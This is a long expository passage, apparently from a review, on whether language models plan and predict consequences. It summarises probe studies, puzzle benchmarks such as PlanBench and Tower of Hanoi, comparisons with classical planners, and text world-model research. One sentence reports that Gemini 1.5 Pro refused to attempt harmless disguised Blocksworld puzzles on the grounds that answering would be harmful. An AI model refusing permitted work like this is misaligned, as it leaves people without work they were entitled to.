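The early hidden states mostly did not predict how long the reasoning would be. Length was predictable on parity because the length of the trace follows the length of the question, which is already in the model's input. The next two tokens were fairly predictable, with the right one among the probe's top five guesses more than half the time. Accuracy generally declined for tokens further ahead, except on tasks whose traces follow a fixed pattern.

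### Why a short horizon leaves room for planning in text

Xu and colleagues call this a "myopic horizon", meaning that hidden states mostly prepare the next step or so and don't contain a precise plan of the whole route. This is as consistent with the view that the planning happens in the text as it is with LeCun's view.

In the game with a ball and five cups, a model that writes down the ball's position after every swap needs to predict only the result of the next swap, no matter how many swaps there are. If the model relies on its text to keep track of the state, we would expect it to look only a short way ahead, which is consistent with the proofs about what transformers can compute in a single pass.

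If the final answer could be read from the first token of every trace, the case for chain of thought would be weaker, because the text might then be an explanation written after the fact. On parity problems, however, the model seems to reach the answer by counting.

But parity requires only prediction, with no actions to choose between and no early step that looks good but turns out badly later. To make up for a short internal horizon, a planner has to write out several options and their results before choosing one, or go back when it reaches a dead end. In the cup example, the wet table would have to appear in the text before the recommended action. A myopic model gains nothing from writing if it starts with "pull the book" and then only justifies that choice.

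### Good moves from a misread board

Noughts and crosses (tic-tac-toe) does involve choosing actions, and a program can work out the best move for each of its 5,478 reachable positions. In *Reasoning or Pattern Exploitation?*, Nagar and Tan (2026) used the game to study what reinforcement learning changes inside small models. They trained three models of 0.5 to 1.5 billion parameters to write reasoning and then a move.

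The best of them, Qwen2.5-1.5B, went from choosing a best move 8.0% of the time to 75.6%. Part of that gain is less impressive than it looks, because many positions have several best moves. When there were at least five legal moves, one version of the trained model chose a best move 63.6% of the time, while picking legal moves at random would have produced one 39.2% of the time.

Nagar and Tan then probed the hidden states before and after training. They scored the probes on a scale where 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect.

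| Property of the position | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Whose turn it is | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| How far the game has progressed | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Strategic situation, such as a guaranteed win or a need to block | 0.69 | 0.68 |

Play improved a great deal, but the hidden states did not represent strategy any better. Nagar and Tan report the same for forks, moves that create two threats at once. The model also didn't recognise that a rotated or mirrored board is the same position. When two such boards each had a single best move, it played corresponding moves in only 60% to 63% of pairs. Accuracy fell to about 50% when the researchers drew the board with characters instead of describing it in words.

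The model uses the position it's given. Nagar and Tan took 100 pairs of boards that differed in where one piece stood and had different best moves. When they copied a hidden state near the top of the model from one board to the other, the model played the other board's best move in 66 cases, compared with 10 without the copying. The same swap had no effect at three lower layers.

The written reasoning often misdescribed the board. These are the positions from two of the traces they print, with the model playing X in the first and O in the second:

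| | First board | Second board |
|---|---|---|
| Top row | empty, O, X | O, O, X |
| Middle row | X, empty, X | X, X, empty |
| Bottom row | O, empty, O | empty, O, X |

On the first board, the model took the centre, which wins at once by completing the middle row. But in its text, the model wrongly predicted a win along the diagonal from the top left to the bottom right, where one square is empty and another holds an O.

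On the second board, the trace looks more like planning, but it misreads the position. The model wrote that if O took the right-hand square of the middle row, X would have to block in the centre, so the move would force a win. X already holds the centre, and O can't avoid losing because X wins on whichever of the two empty squares O leaves open. Nagar and Tan count the move as optimal, which is true but uninformative because O's other move also loses. In another trace, the model described a board with four empty squares as full.

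This is good evidence that a small model can learn to move well while its text predicts consequences that can't happen, but much weaker evidence about reasoning models in general. Even the smaller of the two models in Xu and colleagues' study is more than four times as large as the biggest one here, and when the trained 1.5-billion-parameter model played full games, it lost 84 of them to stronger frontier models. The probes also read the hidden states at the end of the question, before the model had written anything, so they could not have detected a representation of a fork that formed during the reasoning. Nagar and Tan acknowledge both limits and don't claim that their findings apply to frontier models.

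### A chess network, and training for lookahead

The neural network in the chess program Leela Chess Zero, which isn't a language model, has shown more lookahead in a harder game. According to Nainani and colleagues' summary, Jenner and colleagues (2024) found that it represents best moves up to three ply ahead, where a ply is one move by one player. The third move often makes sense only on the board that the first two would produce, so representing it probably requires some knowledge of how moves change the board. Leela gets the exact position as input and learned only from chess, while a language model has to extract the position from text. The result shows that a neural network can learn to look ahead without anyone programming a search into it, but it doesn't show that language models do.

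Developers can also train for lookahead directly. Noci, Bachmann and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking into the Future*, argue that ordinary training favours a short horizon because it scores the model on one next token at a time. In their method, latent lookahead, the model pauses at selected points before writing a token and feeds its own hidden state back in as input several times. The resulting vectors are trained to predict the next several tokens. They can draw on one another, so a later vector can correct an earlier one before the model writes the next token.

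They illustrate this with a small Sudoku. The first blank could hold a 1 or a 3. A later blank can only hold a 3, so the first must be a 1. A model that fills in the blanks from left to right can't be sure of the first without considering the later one.

| Accuracy | Ordinary training | Filler tokens added | Latent lookahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4×4 Sudoku | 78.0% | 86.0% | 93.5% |
| 9×9 Sudoku | 12.5% | 12.5% | 35.5% |
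| Logic questions (ProsQA) | 80.5% | 82.5% | 91.8% |
| Mazes | 18.5% | 19.5% | 21.5% |

On the large Sudoku, filler didn't help, while latent lookahead nearly tripled the score. But some of that gain may come from the serial computation that latent lookahead adds and filler doesn't, since each fed-back vector builds on the one before. The small gain on mazes also suggests that the method doesn't solve planning in general.

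### Foreseeing words and foreseeing effects

Haiku was going to write the word "rabbit" itself, and nothing outside the model could stop it, so predicting the word was much the same as choosing it. But whether the coffee spills onto the table depends on the cup and the book, so the model can be wrong about the spill regardless of what it plans to write.

A probe can make foresight about a model's own words look like foresight about consequences. Suppose a probe predicts from the first token of a trace that the model will recommend "lift the cup first". That would be foresight about the model's own words, and a model that has only learned the advice to move the top thing first would show it too. Similarly, in the tetrahedral numbers example, a feature for the "2" in the formula is foresight about a character in the program, whereas predicting that the program will return 35 when $n$ is 5 would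 be foresight about what the program does.

Chess and Sudoku fall in between, because each written move or number also changes the position. A network trained on enough games can learn those changes from the moves alone, because the rules determine them exactly, whereas no such rules determine the effects of actions in a kitchen.

Researchers could test whether a model foresees effects by giving it the cup problem in two versions, one with a full cup and one with an empty cup. They would train a probe to read from the hidden states whether pulling the book will wet the table, and check the probe on other objects and liquids to make sure it isn't just detecting the word "full". Then they would change the part of the hidden state that the probe reads, so that the model represents a dry table even though the cup is full. If the model now recommends pulling the book, and still describes the cup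 as full when asked, the predicted spill had been guiding its choice.

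## How well reasoning models find plans in symbolic puzzles

Planning researchers like puzzles with exact rules because a program can check every step of a plan, so nobody has to judge whether the plan sounds sensible. A program can also generate new puzzles of any size, which makes it less likely that a model saw the answers in training.

Researchers usually write these puzzles in the Planning Domain Definition Language (PDDL). One file describes the possible facts and actions, and another lists the objects, the starting state and the goal. A validation program checks the proposed plan against both files and accepts it only if every action is allowed and the goal holds at the end.

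### Three blocks and a hand

Blocksworld, the standard example, has a table, some blocks and a hand that can hold one block at a time. There are four actions:

| Action | Preconditions | Facts it adds | Facts it deletes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pick up X | X on the table; nothing on X; hand empty | holding X | X on the table; nothing on X; hand empty |
| Put down X | holding X | X on the table; nothing on X; hand empty | holding X |
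| Take X off Y | X on Y; nothing on X; hand empty | holding X; nothing on Y | X on Y; nothing on X; hand empty |
| Stack X on Y | holding X; nothing on Y | X on Y; nothing on X; hand empty | holding X; nothing on Y |

Take the RAP puzzle again: orange stands on blue, red is on the table, and the goal is orange on red and red on blue. Six actions are enough:

1. Take orange off blue.
2. Put down orange.
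3. Pick up red.
4. Stack red on blue.
5. Pick up orange.
6. Stack orange on red.

If a plan instead puts orange directly onto red and then picks up red, the validator rejects the plan at the pickup, because orange is on top of red.

Another version of the puzzle gives everything a meaningless name. The rule for picking up a block might become: "You can grelp an object only if it is florn and vask and things are dree. Afterwards the object is molt and no longer florn or vask, and things are no longer dree." A planning program solves this version as before, because it never used the meanings of the words. If a model does worse, it was relying on something besides the stated rules, such as general knowledge of blocks or Blocksworld solutions in its training text.

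A drop in accuracy doesn't prove that the model was only retrieving text. People would probably do worse too, because a stack of blocks is easier to simulate than a set of florn objects. A small drop doesn't rule out retrieval either, because a model might recognise Blocksworld from the structure of the four rules, which stays the same.

### From a few percent to about half

The benchmark *PlanBench* (2022) uses such puzzles to test language models. In early tests reported in *On the Planning Abilities of Large Language Models*, two versions of GPT-3 and the open model BLOOM all did badly, although no puzzle had more than five blocks and most could be solved in eight actions or fewer.

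OpenAI's o1, released in September 2024, was the first reasoning model that Kambhampati's group tested. The group published a preliminary evaluation, *LLMs Still Can't Plan; Can LRMs?* (2024), a week after the release. *Planning in Strawberry Fields* (Valmeekam, Stechly and colleagues, 2024) later gave fuller results on 600 puzzles of three to five blocks. If a model was tested both with and without a worked example in the prompt, the table gives its better score. Fast Downward is a classical planning program.

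| | Ordinary names | Disguised names | Random strings as names |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 3.1 405B (no reasoning training) | 62.6% | 3.5% | – |
| o1-mini | 56.6% | 19.1% | 3.5% |
| o1-preview | 97.8% | 52.8% | 37.3% |
| Fast Downward | 100% | 100% | 100% |

LLaMA had the best score on puzzles with ordinary names among ten models without reasoning training. None of those models reached 5% on the disguised puzzles, and Gemini 1.5 Pro refused to attempt them on the grounds that an answer would be harmful. Kambhampati's retrieval argument fits this near-total failure well, but it fits the results of o1-preview, which solved over a third of the puzzles whose names were random strings, much less well.

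o1-preview's success didn't extend to larger puzzles. On 110 problems with 6 to 20 blocks and ordinary names, it solved 23.6%, mostly those that needed fewer than 28 actions. Valmeekam and colleagues also made 100 small puzzles impossible by adding a condition to the goal. The model identified only 27 of them as impossible, wrote full plans for 54, which were necessarily wrong, and returned an empty plan for the other 19. With random names, it identified 16% of the impossible puzzles and wrongly labelled 11.5% of the solvable ones impossible. These results suggest that finding a plan and establishing that none exists are rather different skills.

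### The Illusion of Thinking dispute

In *The Illusion of Thinking*, Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple (June 2025) reported that reasoning models fail completely once puzzles get large enough. They used four puzzles that they could enlarge step by step, and compared models with and without a long chain of thought, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet with thinking on and off. On small puzzles, the models did about as well or better without thinking. Thinking helped on medium puzzles, but on large ones accuracy fell to zero with or without it.

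One puzzle was the Tower of Hanoi, in which the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, never placing a larger disk on a smaller one. With $n$ disks this takes at least $2^n - 1$ moves, and the models' accuracy began to drop sharply at seven or eight disks. Around that point they wrote less reasoning, although they were well below their length limit. Giving them the solution procedure made hardly any difference.

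Lawsen (2025), in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, attributed the models' failures to the test. He argued that the models cut their answers short because the lists of moves were so long. He also pointed out that Shojaee and colleagues had marked models wrong on River Crossing puzzles that have no solution. In River Crossing, pairs of people cross in a small boat under restrictions on who may be together, and six or more pairs cannot all cross if the boat holds three. When Lawsen asked for a program that solves the 15-disk Tower of Hanoi, rather than a list of moves, several models nearly always succeeded, though he ran too few trials for a firm figure.

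Lawsen was right about the impossible puzzles, and Apple's revised paper leaves them out. His point about length explains much less. By his own estimate, a limit of 64,000 tokens is enough for solutions with 12 or 13 disks, so he had to assume that the models stop before reaching the limit. But Shojaee and colleagues found that with eight disks, the first illegal or wrong move typically came around move 40 of 255, which stopping early wouldn't explain.

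In *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025) tested whether solution length explains the failures by asking Gemini 2.5 Pro for only a few Tower of Hanoi moves at a time. The model still struggled at around eight disks. On solvable River Crossing puzzles, it handled 100 pairs with a four-person boat, which takes up to 200 moves, but struggled with four or five pairs and a three-person boat, where very few sequences of moves work.

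The number of moves is therefore a poor measure of how much planning a puzzle takes. In the Tower of Hanoi, a simple rule gives the next move, so a model that goes wrong at move 40 has probably lost track of the disks. That is a weakness in its rollouts, but it is little evidence of whether the model can weigh alternatives. Lawsen's programs show that the models knew the rule, but a computer running the programs would track the disks for them.

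### Frontier models against a classical planner

Later models can keep track for much longer. *The 2025 Planning Performance of Frontier Large Language Models* (Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp, 2025) tested models on 360 newly generated tasks in eight domains from the 2023 International Planning Competition. The domains include Blocksworld with up to 477 blocks, a lift that delivers passengers, and Sokoban, in which a player pushes boxes onto marked squares. The models got one attempt per task and no tools. For comparison, the classical planner LAMA ran on one processor core for up to 30 minutes per task.

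A 2026 revision under the title *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners* added newer models and a stronger classical baseline.

| | Solved with ordinary names (of 360) | Solved with random names (of 360) |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1 | 157 | 93 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 155 | 146 |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 |
| LAMA | 204 | 204 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (2026 revision) | 245 | 231 |
| Best classical planner (2026 revision) | 234 | 234 |

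When the puzzles used random names, DeepSeek R1 solved 41% fewer tasks, GPT-5 26% fewer and Gemini 3.1 Pro only 6% fewer. Kambhampati's main evidence for retrieval therefore largely no longer applies to the best of these models.

Gemini 2.5 Pro also lost only 6% in total when the names were random, but its score fell from 23 to 9 on the lift tasks and rose from 21 to 28 on Blocksworld. Random names shouldn't make Blocksworld easier, so chance may explain some of this, as the model had only one attempt per task. It also wrote considerably more reasoning when the names were random, which suggests that it had to work out in text what it could otherwise have inferred from the familiar names.

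Several of the valid plans had more than 500 actions. At a 1% error rate per action, LeCun's formula would give such a plan less than a 1% chance of being valid, so these models' error rate must be much lower than 1%, at least in some domains.

A long plan needn't involve much foresight, however. Corrêa and colleagues accepted any valid plan, not just the shortest, so a model can solve every Blocksworld task by putting all the blocks on the table and then building the towers from the bottom up. A lift can likewise fetch and deliver its passengers one by one. A model that follows such a method still has to track which blocks are free, but it never has to compare the outcomes of different moves.

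Sokoban is harder to solve with a fixed procedure because the player can push boxes but not pull them, so a box in a corner may be stuck permanently. GPT-5 solved 15 of 45 Sokoban tasks with ordinary names and 7 with random ones. DeepSeek R1 solved 10 with ordinary names and none with random ones, while LAMA solved 21. GPT-5's seven solutions with random names are better evidence of planning than many of the longer plans.

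The classical planners also still need far fewer resources. The GPT-5 experiments cost about $100, whereas LAMA needed only a single core and 8 gigabytes of memory. A classical planner returns only valid plans, but a model's plan must be checked externally, as in Kambhampati's LLM-Modulo.

### What longer reasoning improves

A model can fail to find a plan for several reasons. It may misjudge which moves are legal, get the effects of a move wrong, or not see that a situation is a dead end. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *What We Talk About When We Talk About LLM Planning*, tried to separate these abilities with ACPBench-Hard, a benchmark of 1,040 questions about planning problems in 13 domains. It has 130 questions of each of eight kinds:

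| Question | In the block example |
|---|---|
| Which actions are possible now? | At the start: take orange off blue, or pick up red |
| What would this action change? | Taking orange off blue leaves nothing on blue |
| Where does this plan first go wrong? | At picking up red while orange is on it |
| Which steps could one leave out? | Picking up a block and putting it straight back |
| What is a good next action? | Taking orange off blue |
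| Which fact can never come true? | A block standing on itself |
| Which action can never become possible? | Stacking a block on itself |
| Which fact must hold at some point in every plan (a landmark)? | Nothing on blue |

The last three kinds are about everything that could happen, not just the next step. In one question about deliveries, the correct answer was unloading a plane at a place with no airport, because the plane can never get there. A model instead chose a flight between two airports, which was possible immediately.

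Huang and colleagues tested 11 open models from Alibaba's Qwen, Google's Gemma and IBM's Granite families. The models answered directly, with thinking turned on, or with a scratchpad. In the scratchpad setting, a coding agent kept files listing the states it still had to explore, the states it had visited, dead ends and possible answers.

They then fitted statistical models of the kind that exam designers use to estimate students' abilities. The version they preferred gives each combination of model and setting two abilities, $\theta_1$ and $\theta_2$, and each question two difficulties, $b_1$ and $b_2$:

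$$P(\text{correct}) = \sigma(\theta_1 - b_1)\cdot\sigma(\theta_2 - b_2), \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}$$

Each factor is a probability that equals 50% when the ability equals the difficulty. Because the two factors are multiplied, strength in one ability can't make up for weakness in the other. If the first factor is 90% and the second is 10%, a model answers correctly 9% of the time. Raising the first to 99% only increases this to 9.9%.

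Huang and colleagues call the first ability operational reasoning, meaning the judgement of which actions apply and what they change. The second, structural enumeration, is about which states are reachable at all and what every route must pass through. Model size and reasoning had very different effects on the two:

| Estimated effect on ability | Operational reasoning | Structural enumeration |
|---|---|---|
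| Larger model (per unit of log size) | +4.34 | +0.07 |
| Thinking instead of direct answers | +1.81 | −0.39 |
| Scratchpad instead of direct answers | +1.97 | −1.19 |

Written reasoning helped the models a great deal with following actions and their effects, where the gain of 1.81 in log-odds would lift a 50% chance of a correct answer to 86%. It didn't help them work out what can never happen, and the loss of 0.39 there would lower a 50% chance to 40%. In the largest Qwen3.5 model, with 27 billion parameters, thinking raised overall accuracy from 47.8% to 62.0%, while the scratchpad raised it only to 53.6%. On the quarter of questions that required the most structural enumeration, the scratchpad answers were right 1% of the time.

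The evidence for exactly two abilities is weaker than the evidence that the tasks respond differently. The comparison between statistical models used only 27 combinations of model and setting. When Huang and colleagues held back some of the answers, the two-ability version predicted 86.1% of them correctly, against 84.7% for a version with one ability. The tasks also don't divide cleanly into two groups. Listing every currently possible action is the hardest operational task, but its structural difficulty is higher than that of two of the three reachability and landmark tasks. These tasks may share a need for a complete search through the possibilities, even when every possibility is one step away.

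### Can the models use a list they can't produce?

Huang and colleagues next asked whether the models could do better without having to explore the possible states themselves. They gave the 27-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 a complete list of reachable states, computed by a planning program. In a separate test, the model had to write its own program to explore the states.

| Task | Thinking alone | Complete list in the prompt | Model's own program |
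|---|---|---|---|
| Which fact can never come true? | 56.9% | 70.0% | 35.4% |
| Landmarks | 53.8% | 52.3% | 22.3% |
| Which action can never become possible? | 6.9% | 10.0% | 7.7% |

When the model's own programs failed, it was usually because the model had described the puzzle wrongly in code. Whenever a program explored the states correctly, its final answer was also correct. These failures somewhat weaken Lawsen's argument from programs, because the Tower of Hanoi, unlike most of these puzzles, has a well-known solution in code.

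Huang and colleagues conclude that the model can read a list but can't produce one. The results support this for facts that can never come true, where a second model, Gemma 4 12B, improved by a similar amount when given the complete list. But the complete list left landmark accuracy practically unchanged and barely helped with impossible actions, so the lack of a list can't fully explain the model's errors. Accuracy on facts fell from 55.4% with no list to 36.9% with an incomplete one, apparently because the model treated whatever was missing from the list as impossible.

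They also trained probes on the hidden states of Qwen3.5 models to predict whether a proposed answer was valid. The probes were right 66% of the time on average, while the models' stated judgements were right 50% of the time. For predicting what an action changes, the probes reached 88%, and in 45% of cases the probe was right where the model's output was wrong. For landmarks and impossible actions, the probes reached only about 58%, so the hidden states seem to contain much less information about the answer in those tasks.

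As with the rhymes at a line break, the model doesn't necessarily use information that a probe can read. The 50% figure may also understate the models' ability. In a yes-or-no version of the benchmark, the tested models averaged about 85% on what an action changes. The two tests used different samples and prompts, so their scores aren't directly comparable, but how the question is asked clearly affects the results.

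Huang and colleagues tested no model with more than 27 billion parameters and none of the leading commercial models. Gemini 3.1 Pro's results with random names don't show whether larger models can tell what is unreachable, because a planner needs to find only one route that works. That ability matters most for actions that can't be undone, such as pushing a box into a corner or spilling coffee on a table.

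### What a solved puzzle shows

Success on renamed puzzles is strong evidence against the claim that language models only retrieve plans. It is weaker evidence against LeCun's view, because he had already made an exception for domains in which manipulating symbols is enough. Still, it's hard to see how a language model could solve Sokoban with random names without some internal or written model of what the moves do.

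However, the validator checks only the final plan, and the maze experiments showed that a model can find valid routes after writing a meaningless trace. Apple's and Huang's comparisons of models with thinking turned on and off are better evidence of the text's role. They suggest that writing helps models follow the effects of actions, up to a certain puzzle size, but they don't show that the models compared several outcomes before choosing.

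Failure is also hard to interpret. If a model loses track of eight disks in the Tower of Hanoi when it has the exact rules, one shouldn't trust it to predict a long chain of events in a kitchen. But most everyday plans are short, and a model can draw on what it knows about familiar objects, which it can't do when a puzzle replaces their names with random strings. So a model might foresee a spill and still fail a renamed puzzle.

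In all these puzzles, the researchers supply the rules for how each action changes the state, and the model only has to apply them. The cup problem comes with no such rules, so a model that solves every puzzle might still fail to predict the spill.

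## How well language models predict the next state of an environment

LeCun claims that a language model has no world model to search. Researchers can test this more directly than with planning puzzles by describing a situation to the model, naming an action and asking what happens next, which is what the transition function $f(s_t, a_t)$ predicts. They then carry out the same action in a simulator or on a real computer and compare the result with the model's answer.

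### A cup in a sink

Wang, Todd and colleagues (2024), in *Can Language Models Serve as Text-Based World Simulators?*, recorded 76,369 state changes from 31 small text games about everyday tasks and elementary science. In one of them, a cup stands in a sink and the player turns on the sink. The game updates its list of objects in two stages:

| | Sink | Cup | Stove |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before | off | in the sink, empty | unchanged |
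| Direct effect of the action | on | in the sink, empty | unchanged |
| Further effect in the environment | on | in the sink, full of water | unchanged |

The model receives the first row as structured data, usually with written rules for the game, and has to produce the last one. It gets credit only if every property of every object is right, including those of the stove. These are GPT-4's scores with rules written by a person:

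| GPT-4 had to predict | Something changes | Nothing changes |
|---|---|---|
| Direct effects only | 77.1% | 77.5% |
| Further effects only | 38.6% | 73.8% |
| Both at once | 59.9% | 63.5% |

The score for direct and further effects together is higher than the score for further effects alone because in many cases the only change is the direct one. Without the rules, GPT-4 predicted only 24.4% of the further effects. It also tended to leave them out when it had to predict everything in one step, even where it could predict them separately. The spill in the cup-and-book problem is a further effect, since pulling the book directly moves only the book.

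People did better than GPT-4. Four of the researchers scored 80% on a sample from five games where GPT-4 had done especially badly. The sample was chosen so that GPT-4 would get about half right, so the size of the gap means little.

GPT-4's scores are now mainly of historical interest. In *RLVR-World* (2025), a model with only 1.5 billion parameters roughly matched GPT-4 overall after reinforcement learning on the same games. Its accuracy rose by 34.7 points on steps where nothing changes, but by only 8.9 points on steps where something does. Most of the improvement therefore came from recognising when an action has no effect, which is useful but much easier than predicting what an action will change.

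### Training a model to act as the environment

*From Word to World* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) covered a wider range of environments: household tasks (ALFWorld), simple science experiments (SciWorld), text adventures (TextWorld), online shopping (WebShop) and calls to online services (StableToolBench). Li and colleagues tested commercial models with and without three worked examples, and trained small open models on tens of thousands of recorded runs. A prediction counted as correct only if it matched the environment's response exactly.

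| Exact matches | ALFWorld | SciWorld | TextWorld | WebShop | StableToolBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, no examples | 35.1% | 13.1% | 9.2% | 46.1% | 0.0% |
| GPT-5, three examples | 67.1% | 49.4% | 44.3% | 65.9% | 0.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, three examples | 77.0% | 73.1% | 49.1% | 56.7% | 0.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B after training | 99.9% | 98.6% | 70.6% | 79.1% | 48.9% |

GPT-5 can't have learned much science from three examples, so a good part of its improvement on SciWorld probably came from learning how the environment phrases its responses. The scores without examples therefore understate how well these models predict what happens. The trained model's near-perfect scores have a different limitation, because in ALFWorld and SciWorld the model received a full description of the starting state. An agent in the same room wouldn't know what is inside a closed drawer.

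In ALFWorld, agents succeeded about as often inside the trained model's simulation as in the real environment, even when the room layouts and types were new, so the model hadn't simply memorised the rooms.

To measure drift, Li and colleagues let agents complete whole tasks inside the trained Qwen model, with each predicted response added to the history for the next. They then replayed the agents' actions in the real environment. These are the averages over seven agents:

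| Tasks completed | ALFWorld | SciWorld | TextWorld | WebShop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent works in the real environment | 61.5% | 45.4% | 99.5% | 30.2% |
| Actions from the simulation, replayed | 59.2% | 41.1% | 91.6% | 20.1% |

In the first three environments, most runs that succeeded in simulation also succeeded when replayed in the real environment. This is much better than one would expect from Wang and Todd's estimate for GPT-4. They multiplied its one-step accuracy over ten steps and put the chance of getting all ten right below 1%. But the replay is a more lenient test, because an agent can finish a task even if some predicted states were wrong.

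In WebShop, the simulation drifted because the model can't predict which products a real shop will list. When Li and colleagues started the simulation with real search results, GPT-4o's actions worked nearly as often as in the real shop. Unusual behaviour also caused drift. In TextWorld, the weak agent GPT-4o-mini completed every task inside the simulation, but only 69% of its runs worked when replayed in the real game. The simulation had accepted actions that fail in the real game, perhaps because the model behind it was trained only on runs by the stronger GPT-4o. A planner would face the same problem because it has to consider bad actions as well as good ones.

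Li and colleagues also used the trained model to check purchases in WebShop, which are irreversible because they end the task. Before an agent paid, the model simulated the result, and the purchase went through only if the simulation predicted success. With up to four such checks, success rose from 29.4% to 33.9% for GPT-4o, from 51.0% to 53.8% for GPT-5 and from 61.0% to 65.0% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. With up to 50 checks, GPT-5 and Claude lost most of that gain. A rejected purchase also gives the agent more time to look around, so accurate prediction may not explain all of the improvement.

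### Predictions inside the chain of thought

Those small models learned to predict the environment's response directly. *Qwen-AgentWorld*, which Alibaba's Qwen team published in June 2026, describes two models that instead write a long chain of thought before each prediction. They cover seven domains: external tools, web search, the command line, software engineering, Android phones, web browsers and desktop computers. The team trained them on more than 10 million recorded interactions.

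In one example, a command requests data from a local web server and passes the reply to a program that formats it. The model predicts the result with a rollout in words, where each step depends on the one before. It works out that Node.js isn't installed, so the server never started and nothing is listening. It then concludes that the request will fail silently, and that the formatting program will receive nothing and report a particular error.

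The team's benchmark contains 2,170 predictions about real environments. GPT-5.2 compares each prediction with the real response and rates it for format, facts, consistency, realism and quality. Computed results and file contents must match exactly, but details such as process IDs only have to be plausible.

| Score out of 100 | Web search | Command line | Software engineering | All seven domains |
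|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 37.3 | 53.7 | 66.3 | 58.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 29.3 | 57.5 | 64.6 | 57.8 |
| Qwen3.5-397B, before this training | 30.8 | 55.3 | 64.4 | 54.7 |
| Qwen-AgentWorld-397B | 37.8 | 57.7 | 68.5 | 58.7 |

The Qwen team built both the benchmark and the winning model, whose half-point lead over GPT-5.4 is too small to mean much. The other models' scores matter more for LeCun's claim. GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 predicted the responses about as well as the winner, although the Qwen team hadn't trained them for this task. No model did well on search, which depends on what is on the web that day.

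The Qwen team also examined whether agents make such predictions on their own while working on a task. They trained a smaller, 35-billion-parameter model solely on predicting responses, then gave it command-line tasks from the benchmark Terminal-Bench 2.0. In one task, the agent had to set up a mailing list on a server that kept rejecting the list's address as unknown. Before the training, the model predicted that a new routing rule would be enough, and it kept adjusting the routing until time ran out. After the training, it predicted that the server would reject the address before checking the routing. It added the address to the list of known recipients and solved the task.

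Across these tasks, the team looked for turns in which the reasoning explicitly predicted the environment's response. The training raised the share of correct predictions from 69.9% to 78.3%, while task success rose from 33.3% to 39.6%. Both prediction rates contradict the strong version of LeCun's claim, that language models are "completely incapable" of predicting what their actions will do, at least on a computer. They fit the weaker version, that models don't predict reliably, since more than a fifth of the predictions were still wrong after training.

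It is less clear whether the better predictions caused the better results. The same training may have taught the model more about mail servers in general, and the turns with explicit predictions may not have been equally hard before and after training. *Qwen-AgentWorld* also cites Qian and colleagues (2026), who found that agents given a world model as a separate tool fail to use it well for looking ahead.

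### Writing down only what changes

Wang, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Long-Horizon Textual World Modeling through Structured Reasoning*, tested what kind of written reasoning predicts best over many steps. They compared three ways of predicting the result of a sequence of actions:

- **Step by step.** The model predicts the state after one action, and that prediction becomes the input for the next.
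- **Direct.** The model reads all the actions and predicts only the final state.
- **Structured reasoning.** The model reads all the actions and writes what each one changes, in a single text. A program then applies the changes to the starting state.

In symbols, the structured version is

$$\hat{\Delta}_{1:k} = f(\hat{Z}_t,\ a_t, \dots, a_{t+k-1}), \qquad \tilde{Z}_{t+i} = \text{Apply}(\hat{Z}_t,\ \hat{\Delta}_{1:i})$$

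where $\hat{Z}_t$ is a written description of the starting state, $\hat{\Delta}_i$ is the list of changes caused by the $i$-th of $k$ actions, and $\tilde{Z}_{t+i}$ is the state after $i$ actions. For the cup on the book, the text would be something like this:

| Action | Changes |
|---|---|
| Lift the cup | cup: in the hand; book: nothing on it |
| Set the cup down beside the book | cup: on the table |
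| Pull the book | book: out |

The program carries over everything else, such as the full cup and the dry table, so the model can't miscopy those facts. But if the model pulls the book first and doesn't write that the table gets wet, the program will still list the table as dry.

A version of this method that also rewards accurate intermediate states did best on average in all three test environments. The table shows two of them, ScienceWorld (called SciWorld above) and CEO-Bench, a simulated company in which the model predicts figures such as cash and subscribers. A perfect score is 100.

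| | ScienceWorld, 1 step | 5 steps | 10 steps | CEO-Bench, 1 step | 5 steps | 10 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2, prompted | 82.1 | 79.2 | 68.2 | 92.7 | 81.3 | 69.5 |
| Step by step, from the raw history | 94.5 | 84.7 | 73.7 | 92.5 | 84.3 | 70.3 |
| Step by step, from a written state | 93.3 | 88.6 | 85.4 | 92.2 | 82.8 | 72.2 |
| Direct, from a written state | 91.5 | 88.2 | 87.8 | 92.3 | 83.3 | 78.5 |
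| Structured reasoning | 96.4 | 92.5 | 89.4 | 93.8 | 88.1 | 81.7 |

One-step scores are weak evidence of how good a world model is. On CEO-Bench, repeating the last known figures scores 90.1 one step ahead but only 59.2 ten steps ahead. In Jericho, a set of classic text adventures, step-by-step prediction from the raw history was better at one step but worse from ten steps on.

The extra rewards account for part of the lead at ten steps. When Wang, Gao and colleagues gave the structured and step-by-step versions the same training on CEO-Bench, the structured version scored 76.8 at ten steps and the step-by-step version scored 72.2. Adding the extra rewards raised the structured version's score to 81.7.

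They also compared written changes with ordinary chain of thought on 500 ScienceWorld examples:

| Accuracy score (maximum 1) | Qwen3-4B | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary chain of thought | 0.465 | 0.606 |
| Full state rewritten after every action | 0.499 | 0.597 |
| Only the changes | 0.556 | 0.625 |

The content of the reasoning clearly affects the small model's performance, which is best when the reasoning tracks the state and worst when it is unconstrained. The differences are small for GPT-5.2, perhaps because a stronger model already tracks the state in its ordinary reasoning, though the scores alone can't establish that.

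To see how an error spreads, the researchers added a false loss of $5,000 a week to the simulated company's starting state. This lowered the step-by-step model's score by 11.1 points on average and the fully trained structured model's by 1.7. They interpret the smaller drop as robustness to errors. But the structured model gets the company's history only from the written state, and a faithful simulator should subtract a weekly loss listed there. The small effect may mean that the model detected a conflict with other facts, or that it made little use of the financial information in the state.

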